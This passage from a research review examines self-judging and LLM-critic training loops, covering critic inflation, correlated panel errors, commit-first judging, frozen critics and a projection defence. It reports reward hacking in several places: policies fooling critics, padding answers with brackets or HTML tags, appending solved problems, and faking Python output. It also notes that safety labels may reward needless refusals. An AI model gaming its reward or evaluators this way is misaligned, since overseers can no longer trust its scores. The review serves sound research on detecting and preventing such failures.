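|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| First three, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.311 | 0.086 |

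*Discrimination is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. These are results from one seed.*

Every critic accepted more wrong answers after training, and the largest still accepted more than three-quarters of them. Llama is a partial exception. Its false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, and about half of its loss of discrimination came from accepting fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%), which more convincing errors can't explain.

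Requiring Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, and the average over three seeds was 65%. If the three critics had erred independently at the individual rates in the table, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after. Most of the panel's failures after training therefore come from the rate at which each critic accepts wrong answers on its own, and the rest come from overlap between the critics' errors.

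Zhou also tried other critics inside the loop. Training the Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts still left a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 for self-judging on the same 128 questions. Training on the unanimous verdict of all three critics raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%.

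### The shared-signal argument

Zhou explains these results with a simple model. Each wrong answer has some plausibility, and a more plausible answer never has a lower chance of acceptance from any critic. Among equally plausible answers, the critics decide independently. If three critics have false-positive rates $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the share of wrong answers that they accept unanimously is then

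$$f_{\text{panel}} \ge f_1 f_2 f_3$$

The right-hand side is the rate for fully independent critics, so a shared signal can only make the panel worse than that.

For example, suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible. Each of three critics accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, or 50% overall. Independent critics would unanimously accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three unanimously accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, they unanimously accept 72.9%. Under majority voting, the share of wrong answers accepted would rise from 50% to 97.2%. Zhou proves that the same problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

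The argument assumes that all the critics respond to the same quality in the same direction. The evidence for this is the transfer to Gemma and the larger Qwen models, especially to the 14B critic, which was not on the training panel. A critic that checked the arithmetic might reject plausible wrong answers just as often as clumsy ones, and a unanimous panel that included it would be much safer. A unanimous panel also never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member does, so the inequality doesn't show that a panel is worse than one critic.

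### When several critics are worth having

Using a panel of judges can reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families judged better than a single large model across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias toward its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), groups of five reward models were less prone to over-optimization than single ones, and groups whose members had separate pretraining runs did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning. But the groups did not correct errors that all five members shared, and policies trained on them still overused formulaic answers.

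Adding members soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the average correlation φ between the errors of $k$ critics and converted it into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The errors of nine leading models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a language-inference test, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited panel would reach only 2.6. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on that test but lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent critics of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

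Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, still found only about two effective votes by this measure with 32 critics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from one developer, so choosing the most accurate critics doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues improved panels of five or seven by replacing one or two of the strongest members with weaker but less similar ones, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. Copies of one model add very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), error correlations within the Qwen3 panels were between 0.94 and 0.97.

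These studies measure grading on fixed answers. Training is harder on a panel because it favours the errors its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal such errors. If every critic gives a bad answer the same undeserved bonus, their disagreement doesn't change, and only an outside measure of quality can expose the bonus. Averaging still helped modestly in their experiment. Picking one of 32 answers to each GSM8K question by the average score of five critics gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single critic. Rentschler and Roberts averaged four critics in their training loop, which made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late collapse.

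A varied panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce individual errors in a short loop, but agreement among its members is poor evidence that a heavily trained policy has improved.

### Making the critic answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the critic write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. The critic can see the policy's answer throughout. On 128 questions, this lowered the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) to 1.2%. The rate had been 71.9% when the critic was told to solve the problem itself but didn't have to commit to an answer.

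The 1.2% figure comes from so few questions that it represents about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports it. Zhou hid the policy's answers completely and had the critic solve all 1,319 test questions. Comparing the policy's answers with the critic's led to accepting about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the policy's training.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explored an earlier form of this idea. It found that critics misgraded answers to maths problems they could solve themselves, and that showing a critic its own independent answer as a reference cut the failure rate from 70% to 15%.

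A critic that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, measured on the questions the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a critic, which puts the limit at 7%. The actual rate is lower because two wrong answers to a sum rarely match.

Zhou attributes the whole improvement to committing first, but the critics may also have differed in how much they could reason. The ordinary critic had at most 256 tokens and had to give its score before its explanation. In later runs, the critic that solved problems blind had reasoning switched on and 2,048 tokens. Telling a critic to solve the problem first does little good if the format leaves no room to do so. Giving both critics the same room to reason would show how much of the effect comes from the commitment.

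The blind-solving critic also worked as a training reward. Over three seeds, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the inflation didn't appear. Accuracy stayed flat, much as it had with the real answer key. This is unsurprising because the critic solves 93% of the problems, so its answers mostly match the key.

### When the critic's own answer is wrong

Having the critic commit to its own solution first requires a critic that can do the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems, where critics chose among 16 programs from Qwen3-1.7B. The critics were allowed to reason, and hidden tests measured correctness. Committing to a solution first reduced the 8B critic's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points. The 1.7B critic's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

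Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence in a search that repeatedly kept the highest-scoring programs and generated new ones from them. The score combined a critic's verdict with a few visible tests. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the critic had to commit to its own solution before judging, none did. On a task about parsing durations, committing first raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The critic's own solution accepted malformed input, and in one run the programs' score on the hidden tests settled at exactly the score of that solution.

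Gozel suggests having the critic solve some of the tasks before anyone relies on it. Model size is a poor substitute for this check. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 solved it once. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined 24 default critic configurations in popular evaluation software. None required the critic to commit to an answer first, and nine used the weaker instruction to work the problem out.

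A critic working from a wrong answer also rejects correct answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving critics a deliberately false solution raised their average grading error from at most 12% of the marks to between 29% and 60%.

A fixed rule should also decide whether the answers match. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small critic that had the true answer but scored responses from 1 to 5. The policy learned to raise that score by adding stray brackets and HTML tags, while accuracy on GSM8K peaked early.

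The remaining condition is that the critic and the policy make different mistakes. Zhou's main runs met it easily because the critic could reason and the policy couldn't. If both had reasoned in the same way, they would probably have reached the same wrong answer more often. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the policy was rewarded when its own answers agreed. It learned to answer 0 to every science question, even when its working had reached the right result. A frozen critic wouldn't have rewarded that, but it could still make the same mistakes the policy started with.

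### How far the result reaches

Suppressing reasoning lowered accuracy without changing the task, but it also makes the 73.5-point gap a poor estimate for ordinary training. The programming experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to that condition, although it involved only selection, without training. As the 1.7B critic chose from more programs, up to 16 per problem, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

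Even without reasoning, inflation occurred in only some runs. Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with Gemma-3-12B and five seeds. In three runs, approval rose by 16 to 21 points and accuracy didn't change significantly. In the other two, approval didn't rise. One run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a loop is safe. Unlike the Qwen runs, the three inflated runs also produced longer answers, and the share hitting the length limit rose from 14% to about 40%.

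For image models, the main obstacle is that a description has no single correct wording. Two good captions of the small train may mention different things, so a critic that accepted only captions matching its own would reject good captions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a related problem in text. A reference answer helped critics on questions with one answer, but for news summaries, placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. The Arena-Hard prompt, reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), already instructs the critic to write its own answer on open-ended tasks before giving an overall preference, but that preference doesn't have to follow from the answer.

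Some details in a caption can still be checked automatically. A critic could count the train's cars before it reads any captions, and a program could compare that count with the number in each caption. The critic in the park-bench example seems a good candidate, since it answered correctly when asked directly. For the rest of a caption, researchers would need human judges or an outside grader, and would have to check how well the critic agrees with them after each round. Questions about chosen details would also miss invented details that nobody thought to ask about.

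## Separating bad labels from the feedback loop: the frozen-critic experiment

A self-judging loop can get worse for two reasons. Its critic may label answers wrongly, which would harm any model trained on those labels. Training on those labels may also change the critic, so that it labels the next round's answers even less reliably. Running the loop alone can't separate these effects. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained a model on its own judgments of moral arguments, could not attribute the resulting habits to self-judging because none of its runs used a fixed critic.

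In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted one round's labels by a known amount, then continued training with either a self-judging critic or a frozen one. Most of the later damage occurred only with the self-judging critic.

### Agreement on the policy's current answers

Self-reward fidelity is the critic's agreement with an outside grader on answers from the current policy:

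$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the critic's score for answer $y$ and $o$ is the outside grader's score, both between 0 and 1. When the critic and the grader give yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. Because the answers come from the current policy, fidelity can change even when the critic doesn't.

Suppose the policy writes ten answers, and the outside grader rates nine of them safe. The critic accepts eight of the safe answers and the unsafe one. The critic and the grader agree on eight of the ten answers, so fidelity is 80%. A critic that accepted every answer regardless of content would score 90%.

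That weakness matters for the main experiment, where Llama-3.1-8B began with 89.9% of its answers rated safe and a fidelity of 84.8%, lower than if its critic had accepted every answer. After three undisturbed rounds of self-judging, the share rated safe was 92.2% and fidelity was 91.1%. Fidelity alone can't show whether the critic became more accurate or mostly more lenient.

GPT-5 was the outside grader for both fidelity and answer quality, so any bias it has affects both measures. Zhu and colleagues checked for this in one stress test by replacing GPT-5 with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Final answer quality stayed between 50.5% and 51.5% with either grader. This suggests that GPT-5's biases had little effect on the result, although the check covers only one policy and one task.

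The "safe" label may also reward unnecessary refusals. The criteria in the critic's prompt require a refusal when a question is harmful and an ethical answer without dangerous information when it isn't, but a policy that refused every question would probably pass. If GPT-5 applied the same criteria, some of the rise from 89.9% to 92.2% could come from unnecessary refusals.

### One corrupted round, then two critics

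The training loop followed the self-rewarding recipe, with five answers to each question and a verdict of safe or unsafe on each.

In the first round, Zhu and colleagues flipped a random share of the critic's correct verdicts. Flipping 15% of them lowered the labels' agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8% to 72.1%, and flipping 80% lowered it to 17.0%. They then trained two copies of the model with the same pairs, settings and random seeds, so both copies had essentially the same weights after round one.

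The flipping stopped after round one. In rounds two and three, one copy judged its own answers with its updated weights, while the original model judged the other copy's answers. Both copies kept training and wrote new answers each round.

| Agreement of first-round labels | Change in round 1 | Further change by round 3, self-judging | Further change by round 3, frozen critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
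| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | – | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

*Changes in answer quality, in percentage points. The round 1 figures are calculated from the three-round totals.*

At 72.1% agreement, the corrupted labels did almost no immediate harm. Quality then fell by 12.8 points with self-judging and by 0.1 with the frozen critic. At 17.0% agreement, where most labels were wrong, quality fell by about 30 points in the first round alone. The self-judging model ended at 11.6%, and the frozen-critic model ended at about 54%.

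The two policies were the same after round one, and both loops used the same DPO settings. The difference must therefore come from their critics, not from the compounding caused by resetting the reference model, so it is amplification in the strict sense.

In the rows for 80.6% and 76.3%, answer quality rose by a point or two after one round, but the update had already damaged the critic enough to reverse the gain later. Evaluating a loop after a single round can therefore be misleading.

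The frozen critic was the original model, and its later labels contained none of the planted errors. The comparison therefore shows how errors from one bad round spread through shared weights, but it doesn't test a frozen critic that makes the same mistakes every round. Such a critic could still compound a fixed bias.

Zhu and colleagues' stress tests come closer to that case. They altered only the training prompts, in ways that made the critic's labels less reliable throughout. In one test, quality fell by 2.5 points in the first round with either critic. Over the next two rounds, it fell by another 12.9 points with self-judging but rose by 0.3 with the frozen critic. In the other test, quality fell by about nine points in the first round, then fell by another 9.3 with self-judging but rose by 1.6 with the frozen critic.

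Another control would show whether the damage compounds in later rounds. If the researchers froze the critic just after the corrupted round, it would stay damaged but couldn't get any worse. A smaller loss than under self-judging would show that the critic's further deterioration mattered. The existing comparison can't separate the effect of that deterioration from the lasting effect of one bad update.

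The further loss under self-judging was smaller at 67.8% agreement than at 72.1%, even though more of the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their related defence comparisons don't establish statistical significance. The difference between the two critics is large and always in the same direction, but the exact losses could change if the experiment were repeated.

### Where training turns from gain to loss

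Zhu and colleagues describe a phase-transition region, a range of starting fidelity over which self-judging goes from helping to harming. For Llama-3.1-8B, three rounds improved the answers when initial agreement was at least 84.8%. As initial agreement fell from 80.6% to 72.1%, the total change went from +0.3 to −13.3 points. When the researchers corrected some of the critic's mistakes instead of adding new ones, quality reached 95.6%.

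Even without planted errors, Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% during training, and its fidelity fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. Its initial answer quality gave little indication of this decline, since it was only 1.3 points below the 8B model's. Correcting 10% or 20% of its critic's mistakes raised initial fidelity to 74.6% or 77.4%, but answer quality still stopped improving. When 30% or more were corrected, the model improved for a round or two and then levelled off.

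CREAM, which gives labels less weight when successive critics disagree, reduced the 3B model's decline but still left the model at 56.4%. The other two models did well without intervention; Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, rose from 86.6% to 90.1%.

No single fidelity threshold applies to all models. The 3B and 8B critics both started with a fidelity of about 72%, but the 3B model lost 43 points and the 8B model lost 13. One reason may be that fidelity counts two kinds of error together, accepting unsafe answers and rejecting safe ones. Of the answers the 3B critic judged, 88.6% were safe, so with a fidelity of 71.8% it must have wrongly rejected at least 19% of the safe ones. The same calculation for the 8B critic gives a minimum of only 6%.

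Theory suggests that the critic's discrimination, the gap between its acceptance rates for good and bad answers, matters more than its overall agreement. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with random reward errors and finds that errors mainly slow learning while discrimination is positive, but wrong answers take over once it falls below zero.

Discrimination can reach zero while most labels are still right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are safe, and a critic accepts 820 of the safe answers (91%) and 80 of the unsafe ones (80%). It agrees with the grader 84% of the time, and its discrimination is 11 points. If 15% of its correct verdicts are flipped, it accepts 697 safe answers (77.4%) and 83 unsafe ones (83%). Agreement is still 71.4%, but the labels now slightly favour unsafe answers.

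These acceptance rates are illustrative, but the pattern would explain why the first update on the 8B model stopped helping somewhere between 76.3% and 72.1% agreement. It would also explain why the threshold varies with the task, because the same agreement rate implies a different ability to tell good answers from bad ones depending on how common good answers are.

Monitoring fidelity still requires little grading. On the 8B model after three rounds, fidelity estimates from 32 graded answers averaged 90.5% in normal training and 73.3% in a stress test, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. These estimates can distinguish a healthy run from a badly damaged one, but they are too noisy to locate a model within a transition region 8.5 points wide. With 256 answers, the standard deviations fell to 1.1 and 1.7 points.

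### How a bad answer update reaches the critic

The proposed mechanism is simple. Let $g$ be the gradient that training follows to improve the answers, and let $g_C$ be the gradient of a loss $L_C$ that measures how badly the critic judges. After a small step of size η on the shared weights, the critic's loss changes by about

$$L_C(\theta-\eta g)-L_C(\theta)\approx-\eta\,(g_C\cdot g)$$

Training on answers also improves the critic if the two gradients point broadly the same way, so that their dot product is positive, and makes the critic worse if they point in opposing directions.

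Suppose a model has only two weights and the critic's gradient is (2, 0), so only the first weight affects judgment. Good labels give an answer gradient of (1, 3). The dot product of the two gradients is 2, so a step of 0.01 lowers the critic's loss by about 0.02. If wrong labels change the answer gradient to (−1, 3), the same step raises that loss by about 0.02.

Zhu and colleagues prove both cases for sufficiently small steps. They also measured the gradients across the model's layers and attention heads. The answer-quality gradient generally aligned with the critic's, but in one stress test the self-judging gradient often opposed it.

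The proof covers a single update on a fixed batch of answers. It assumes that the labels are bad enough to reverse the alignment and doesn't derive how many wrong labels that takes. It also leaves out the answers the policy produces after the update, which may be harder to judge. A theory of collapse over several rounds would have to connect lower fidelity to a worse gradient in the next round, and Zhu and colleagues leave that for future work.

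Fu and colleagues cover many rounds, but their theorem concerns the model's confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is right. It therefore does not rule out a collapse like the 3B model's, even though they present their result as a safeguard against a flawed starting model amplifying its own biases.

### Shielding the directions that affect judgment

If answer training damages the critic through shared weights, one remedy is to restrict the parts of each update that would change the critic's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues call their version Projection Decoupling Defense.

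They choose 16 question-and-answer pairs as probes. At the start of each round, they calculate how a small change in each weight would shift the critic's preference between "safe" and "unsafe" on each probe. These 16 gradients define the directions to protect. If Q holds perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each planned weight change Δ becomes

$$\hat{\Delta}=\Delta-\alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

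With α = 0.5, the method removes half of the part that lies in the protected directions and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-weight example, it would shrink (−1, 3) to (−0.5, 3) and halve the damage to the critic. The probes need no correct labels, and the extra calculation added 2.4% to training time.

The defence helped most where the loop was unstable. In undisturbed training, it raised the 3B model's final quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting point of 88.6%. The other three models ended 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the defence than without it. Across the stress tests with the plain self-rewarding method, the defence raised final quality by 2.9 to 34.5 points.

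Part of the defence's benefit came from making the updates smaller. In one stress test on the 8B model, ordinary self-judging ended at 74.5% and the defence at 85.2%. Shrinking the updates to the same size without changing their direction gave 79.4%, and removing random directions gave 79.9%. Nearly half of the 10.7-point improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing which directions affect judgment.

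The method also cannot distinguish changes that would improve the critic from changes that would harm it. Zhu and colleagues used labelled judgments to classify what the defence removed. In normal training, 45% of the removed update (measured by squared size) would have improved the critic and 40% would have harmed it. Under the stress test, 76% would have harmed it. Removing everything in the protected directions gained only 0.3 points under stress and lost 1.4 points in normal training, so they chose to remove half.

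Probes from one task only weakly protect accuracy on other tasks. Safety probes raised final accuracy under stress by 2.8 points on general knowledge and 3.2 on science reasoning, compared with 10.7 on safety.

### When freezing the critic isn't enough

Freezing the critic can't prevent harm in the first round, because the frozen and self-judging critics are still identical then. In a stress test on Qwen-2.5-7B, quality with a frozen critic dropped from 86.6% to 79.1% in one round and recovered only to 79.4% by the third. The projection defence, which limits updates from the first round onward, finished at 81.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen critic did better than the defence, with 87.7% compared to 85.2%.

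Freezing the critic also prevents it from improving. In undisturbed training of the 8B model, final quality was 91.5% with the frozen critic, slightly below the 92.2% with self-judging.

In some experiments, a fixed critic is more fragile than one that changes with the policy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for self-certainty, a measure of confidence in its own answers. When a frozen copy of the model supplied the score, the policy learned after about 100 updates to raise it by appending an already-solved problem to its answer. This did not happen when the current policy supplied the score. But Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect reward checks, point out that the stable run lasted only 150 steps, and that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compromises between the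 two approaches by using labels from a teacher model that slowly follows the policy.

A critic can also change without learning from its own scores. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write hard tasks, another to answer them, and a separate critic to score the answers. After each round, they retrained the critic on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. They assumed that the answering model would beat the task-writing model, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks would beat one written in a single attempt.

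These assumptions did not always hold. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the supposedly better answer in 87.9% of the first round's role-based pairs but only 21.1% of its subtask pairs. The subtask labels were right more often than not from the fourth round on, while agreement on the role-based pairs fell to about 66%.

The policy nevertheless improved through all ten rounds. With a frozen critic, it improved at the same pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, ending 1.7 points lower than with the changing critic on tests with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Wolf and colleagues likewise found less over-optimization when they retrained the critic on outside labels. Whether a changing critic is harmful therefore depends on whether the information that changes it comes from somewhere other than its own verdicts.

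### Random flips are a mild kind of error

Zhu and colleagues flipped randomly chosen verdicts, whereas a biased critic's errors depend on some feature of the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to add and subtract decimals, with a checker whose mistakes they controlled.

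Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped at a lower level, because the model could be rewarded whether or not its sum was right. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model began to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output instead of doing the arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since accuracy could collapse even when false acceptances were rare at the start.

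Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their review that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They report that models differ greatly in how well they tolerate random errors. Qwen2.5-7B still learned mathematics well with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Zhu and colleagues' central comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B, so it may overstate how easily other models would fail.

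About nine in ten answers were safe to begin with, so most of the planted flips marked a safe answer as unsafe. Errors after the first update weren't random, because they came from a critic trained on the flipped labels. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that errors in a related kind of self-rewarding compound and are concentrated in mistakes the model is confident about.

Freezing would probably look less effective with a systematically biased critic than it did here. A frozen critic with a lasting preference for invented detail would repeat that bias every round, so the 0.1-point loss at 72.1% agreement is close to a best case. The frozen-critic comparisons also ran for only three rounds, which may be too few for training to expose such a weakness. When Zhu and colleagues extended their stress tests to six rounds with self-judging, quality kept falling, to 41.4% in one test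 and 25.6% in the other.

### The same comparison in an image generator

All of these experiments use text. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, made a similar comparison on Scale-RAE, a model that can both generate and interpret images. The reward was how strongly the model answered "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. They trained the same set of weights in both conditions, but computed the reward with the current weights in one and the original weights in the other. They ran each condition five times.

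Sharing weights damaged the critic here too. Chen and Pan had it score a fixed set of good and bad images throughout training. The chance that it ranked a good image above a bad one fell from 81% to 63% with shared weights and stayed at 81% with frozen ones.

But freezing the critic preserved much less of the policy's quality than in the text experiment. On GenEval, which tests whether generated images contain what the prompt asked for, the score fell by 9.4 points with shared weights and by 7.6 with the frozen critic. The images remained varied and looked normal, but they strayed from their prompts, as when a white truck became a van.

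The difference from Zhu and colleagues' result may come from the training method. Chen and Pan used a form of GRPO, which gives a policy many more chances than three rounds of DPO to find a frozen critic's mistakes. The frozen critic also became out of date as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the correlation between its rankings and those of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the critic on its own labels helped only briefly, and each of the five retrainings restored less agreement than the one before.

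As a remedy, Chen and Pan froze the critic after a short warm-up and had the outside models score about one image in 16, focusing on images that the current weights scored much higher than the frozen weights did. This raised the GenEval score from 49.5 before training to 60.2. Using an outside critic for every image gave 56.0. Freezing the critic after the warm-up without any outside scores gave 44.9, which is lower than the score before training.

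## Are the gains real? Random pairs and other checks on hallucination and understanding

LLaVA-Critic's policy made most of its gains even when the critic had no training as a judge. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct control, pairing a policy's answers at random instead of by a critic's judgment. On one hallucination score, random pairs gave about 60% of the improvement from the critic's pairs.

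### One round of DPO on random pairs

The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model. It generated 16 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, half of them requests for captions and half exam-style questions about images. Li and colleagues built three training sets from these answers. The first paired the answers that a critic scored highest and lowest. The second used a fixed rule to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, checking captions with CHAIR and the other answers by exact match. The third paired two random answers and labelled one better regardless of content. They trained a separate copy of the policy on each set for one round.

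| Training pairs | Number | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 | 54.6 | 33.4 |
| Critic | 2,000 | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 | 52.8 | 33.8 |
| Rule | 3,462 | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 | 54.2 | 34.6 |
| Random | 1,999 | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 | 53.4 | 33.2 |

*CHAIR scores cover 500 captions. MathVista (mathematics) and MMMU (college subjects) show the percentage of correct answers.*

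CHAIRs fell by 5.6 points with the critic's pairs and by 3.4 with random pairs. From a before-and-after comparison alone, a reader would have attributed all 5.6 points to the critic. The three sets rank differently on CHAIRi, where the rule's pairs did clearly best and random pairs made almost no difference.

On CHAIRs, the gap between the critic and random choice is 11 captions out of 500, or 2.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues give no uncertainty range for CHAIRs. If the two sets of captions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points. Both policies described the same images, so the actual standard error is probably smaller, but the data aren't enough to tell whether the critic beat random choice.

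Random pairs may not have helped at all. In theory, DPO on random labels should leave the policy roughly unchanged. After training on random pairs, the captions were as long as before, and almost the same share of their object mentions was false. The false mentions may have been concentrated in fewer captions by chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that DPO on a model's own answers mildly reduces hallucination regardless of the labels, and that they have not yet shown that the critic affects the policy. They found much the same with an image generator, where every version trained on selected images scored within two points of its random control.

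However, the critic in this test was a weak judge of captions. When it chose one caption out of 16, 39.7% of its choices contained an invented object, averaged over four sets of captions, compared with 39.1% for random choice. The training was also light. The DPO loss fell only from 0.69 to between 0.64 and 0.68, and about a fifth to a quarter of the pairs dropped out because they were too long. Even training on the rule's pairs did no better on CHAIRs than training on random ones, although the rule for captions was CHAIR itself.

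A good critic might therefore still beat random pairs by a wide margin over more rounds, but a drop of three or four points in CHAIRs after one round is weak evidence that the critic is good.

### Choosing a critic by its benchmark score

Benchmark scores may not be a reliable way to choose a better critic. Benchmarks for critics measure how often a critic picks the answer marked as better in a fixed set of pairs. Li and colleagues found that these scores didn't predict which of their critics would choose better answers from a policy.

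Li and colleagues trained most of their critics on captions with small planted errors. "Two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence", and the critic learned to score the original higher. They trained two critics on separate quarters of the same altered captions. The two scored about the same on a general benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed more on hallucination and reasoning. The second critic did better on 749 pairs that test for hallucination (78.4% against 72.0%), while the first did better on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

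Another critic learned from the policy's own answers, labelled by the rule. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a standard test for image critics, while critics trained on altered captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%. Yet when it picked the best of 16 captions, CHAIRs was 5.1 points lower than for the policy's default captions (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). One of the critics trained on altered captions raised CHAIRs by about 2.5 points.

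The training labels and the test score both came from CHAIR, so the result shows only that the chosen captions named fewer absent objects. The explanation is still plausible. The benchmark pairs come from other models, whereas a training loop needs a critic that can rank one policy's own answers. The critics trained on altered captions could spot a single planted error in a caption at least 93% of the time, but couldn't tell which of 16 real captions was the most accurate.

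Earlier research found a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench scores and success at choosing answers to exam questions. That research tested critics that write out their verdicts, on questions with definite answers, so benchmark scores may be more useful in that setting than for captions.

### When hallucination falls and understanding falls with it

A real reduction in hallucination can also come with lower scores on other benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues compared five preference-training methods on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. One of them, RLAIF-V, scores an answer by combining a model's judgments of its separate sentences. It raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.94 to 3.04 out of 6, by far the largest gain of the five. But it lowered MME perception from 1,511 to 1,363, MME cognition from 348 to 303 and MM-Vet from 31.1 to 26.7, though MMStar rose from 33.3 to 35.4.

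*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with ordinary DPO. Its main training set had 180,000 pairs in which the worse answers contained deliberately induced errors, so no critic had to rank the answers.

| Policy | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Coverage | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-v1.5-7B** | 54.7 | 15.9 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 |
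| DPO | 43.3 | 10.0 | 58.4 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 |
| DA-DPO | 39.7 | 9.9 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 |
| **LLaVA-OneVision-7B** | 41.3 | 8.1 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580.4 |
| DPO | 34.3 | 8.6 | 66.5 | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545.4 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0 | 8.0 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1551.4 |

*GQA and SEED-Bench test general understanding of images. Coverage comes from AMBER, a different set of images from the one behind the CHAIR scores.*

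With plain DPO, LLaVA-v1.5's captions improved on both CHAIR scores and covered more real objects, but its GQA accuracy fell by 16.7 points. Some of that drop could come from format, because GQA expects short answers and a model trained on long ones may reply in full sentences. Format is less likely to explain the 8.3-point drop on SEED-Bench, which is multiple-choice.

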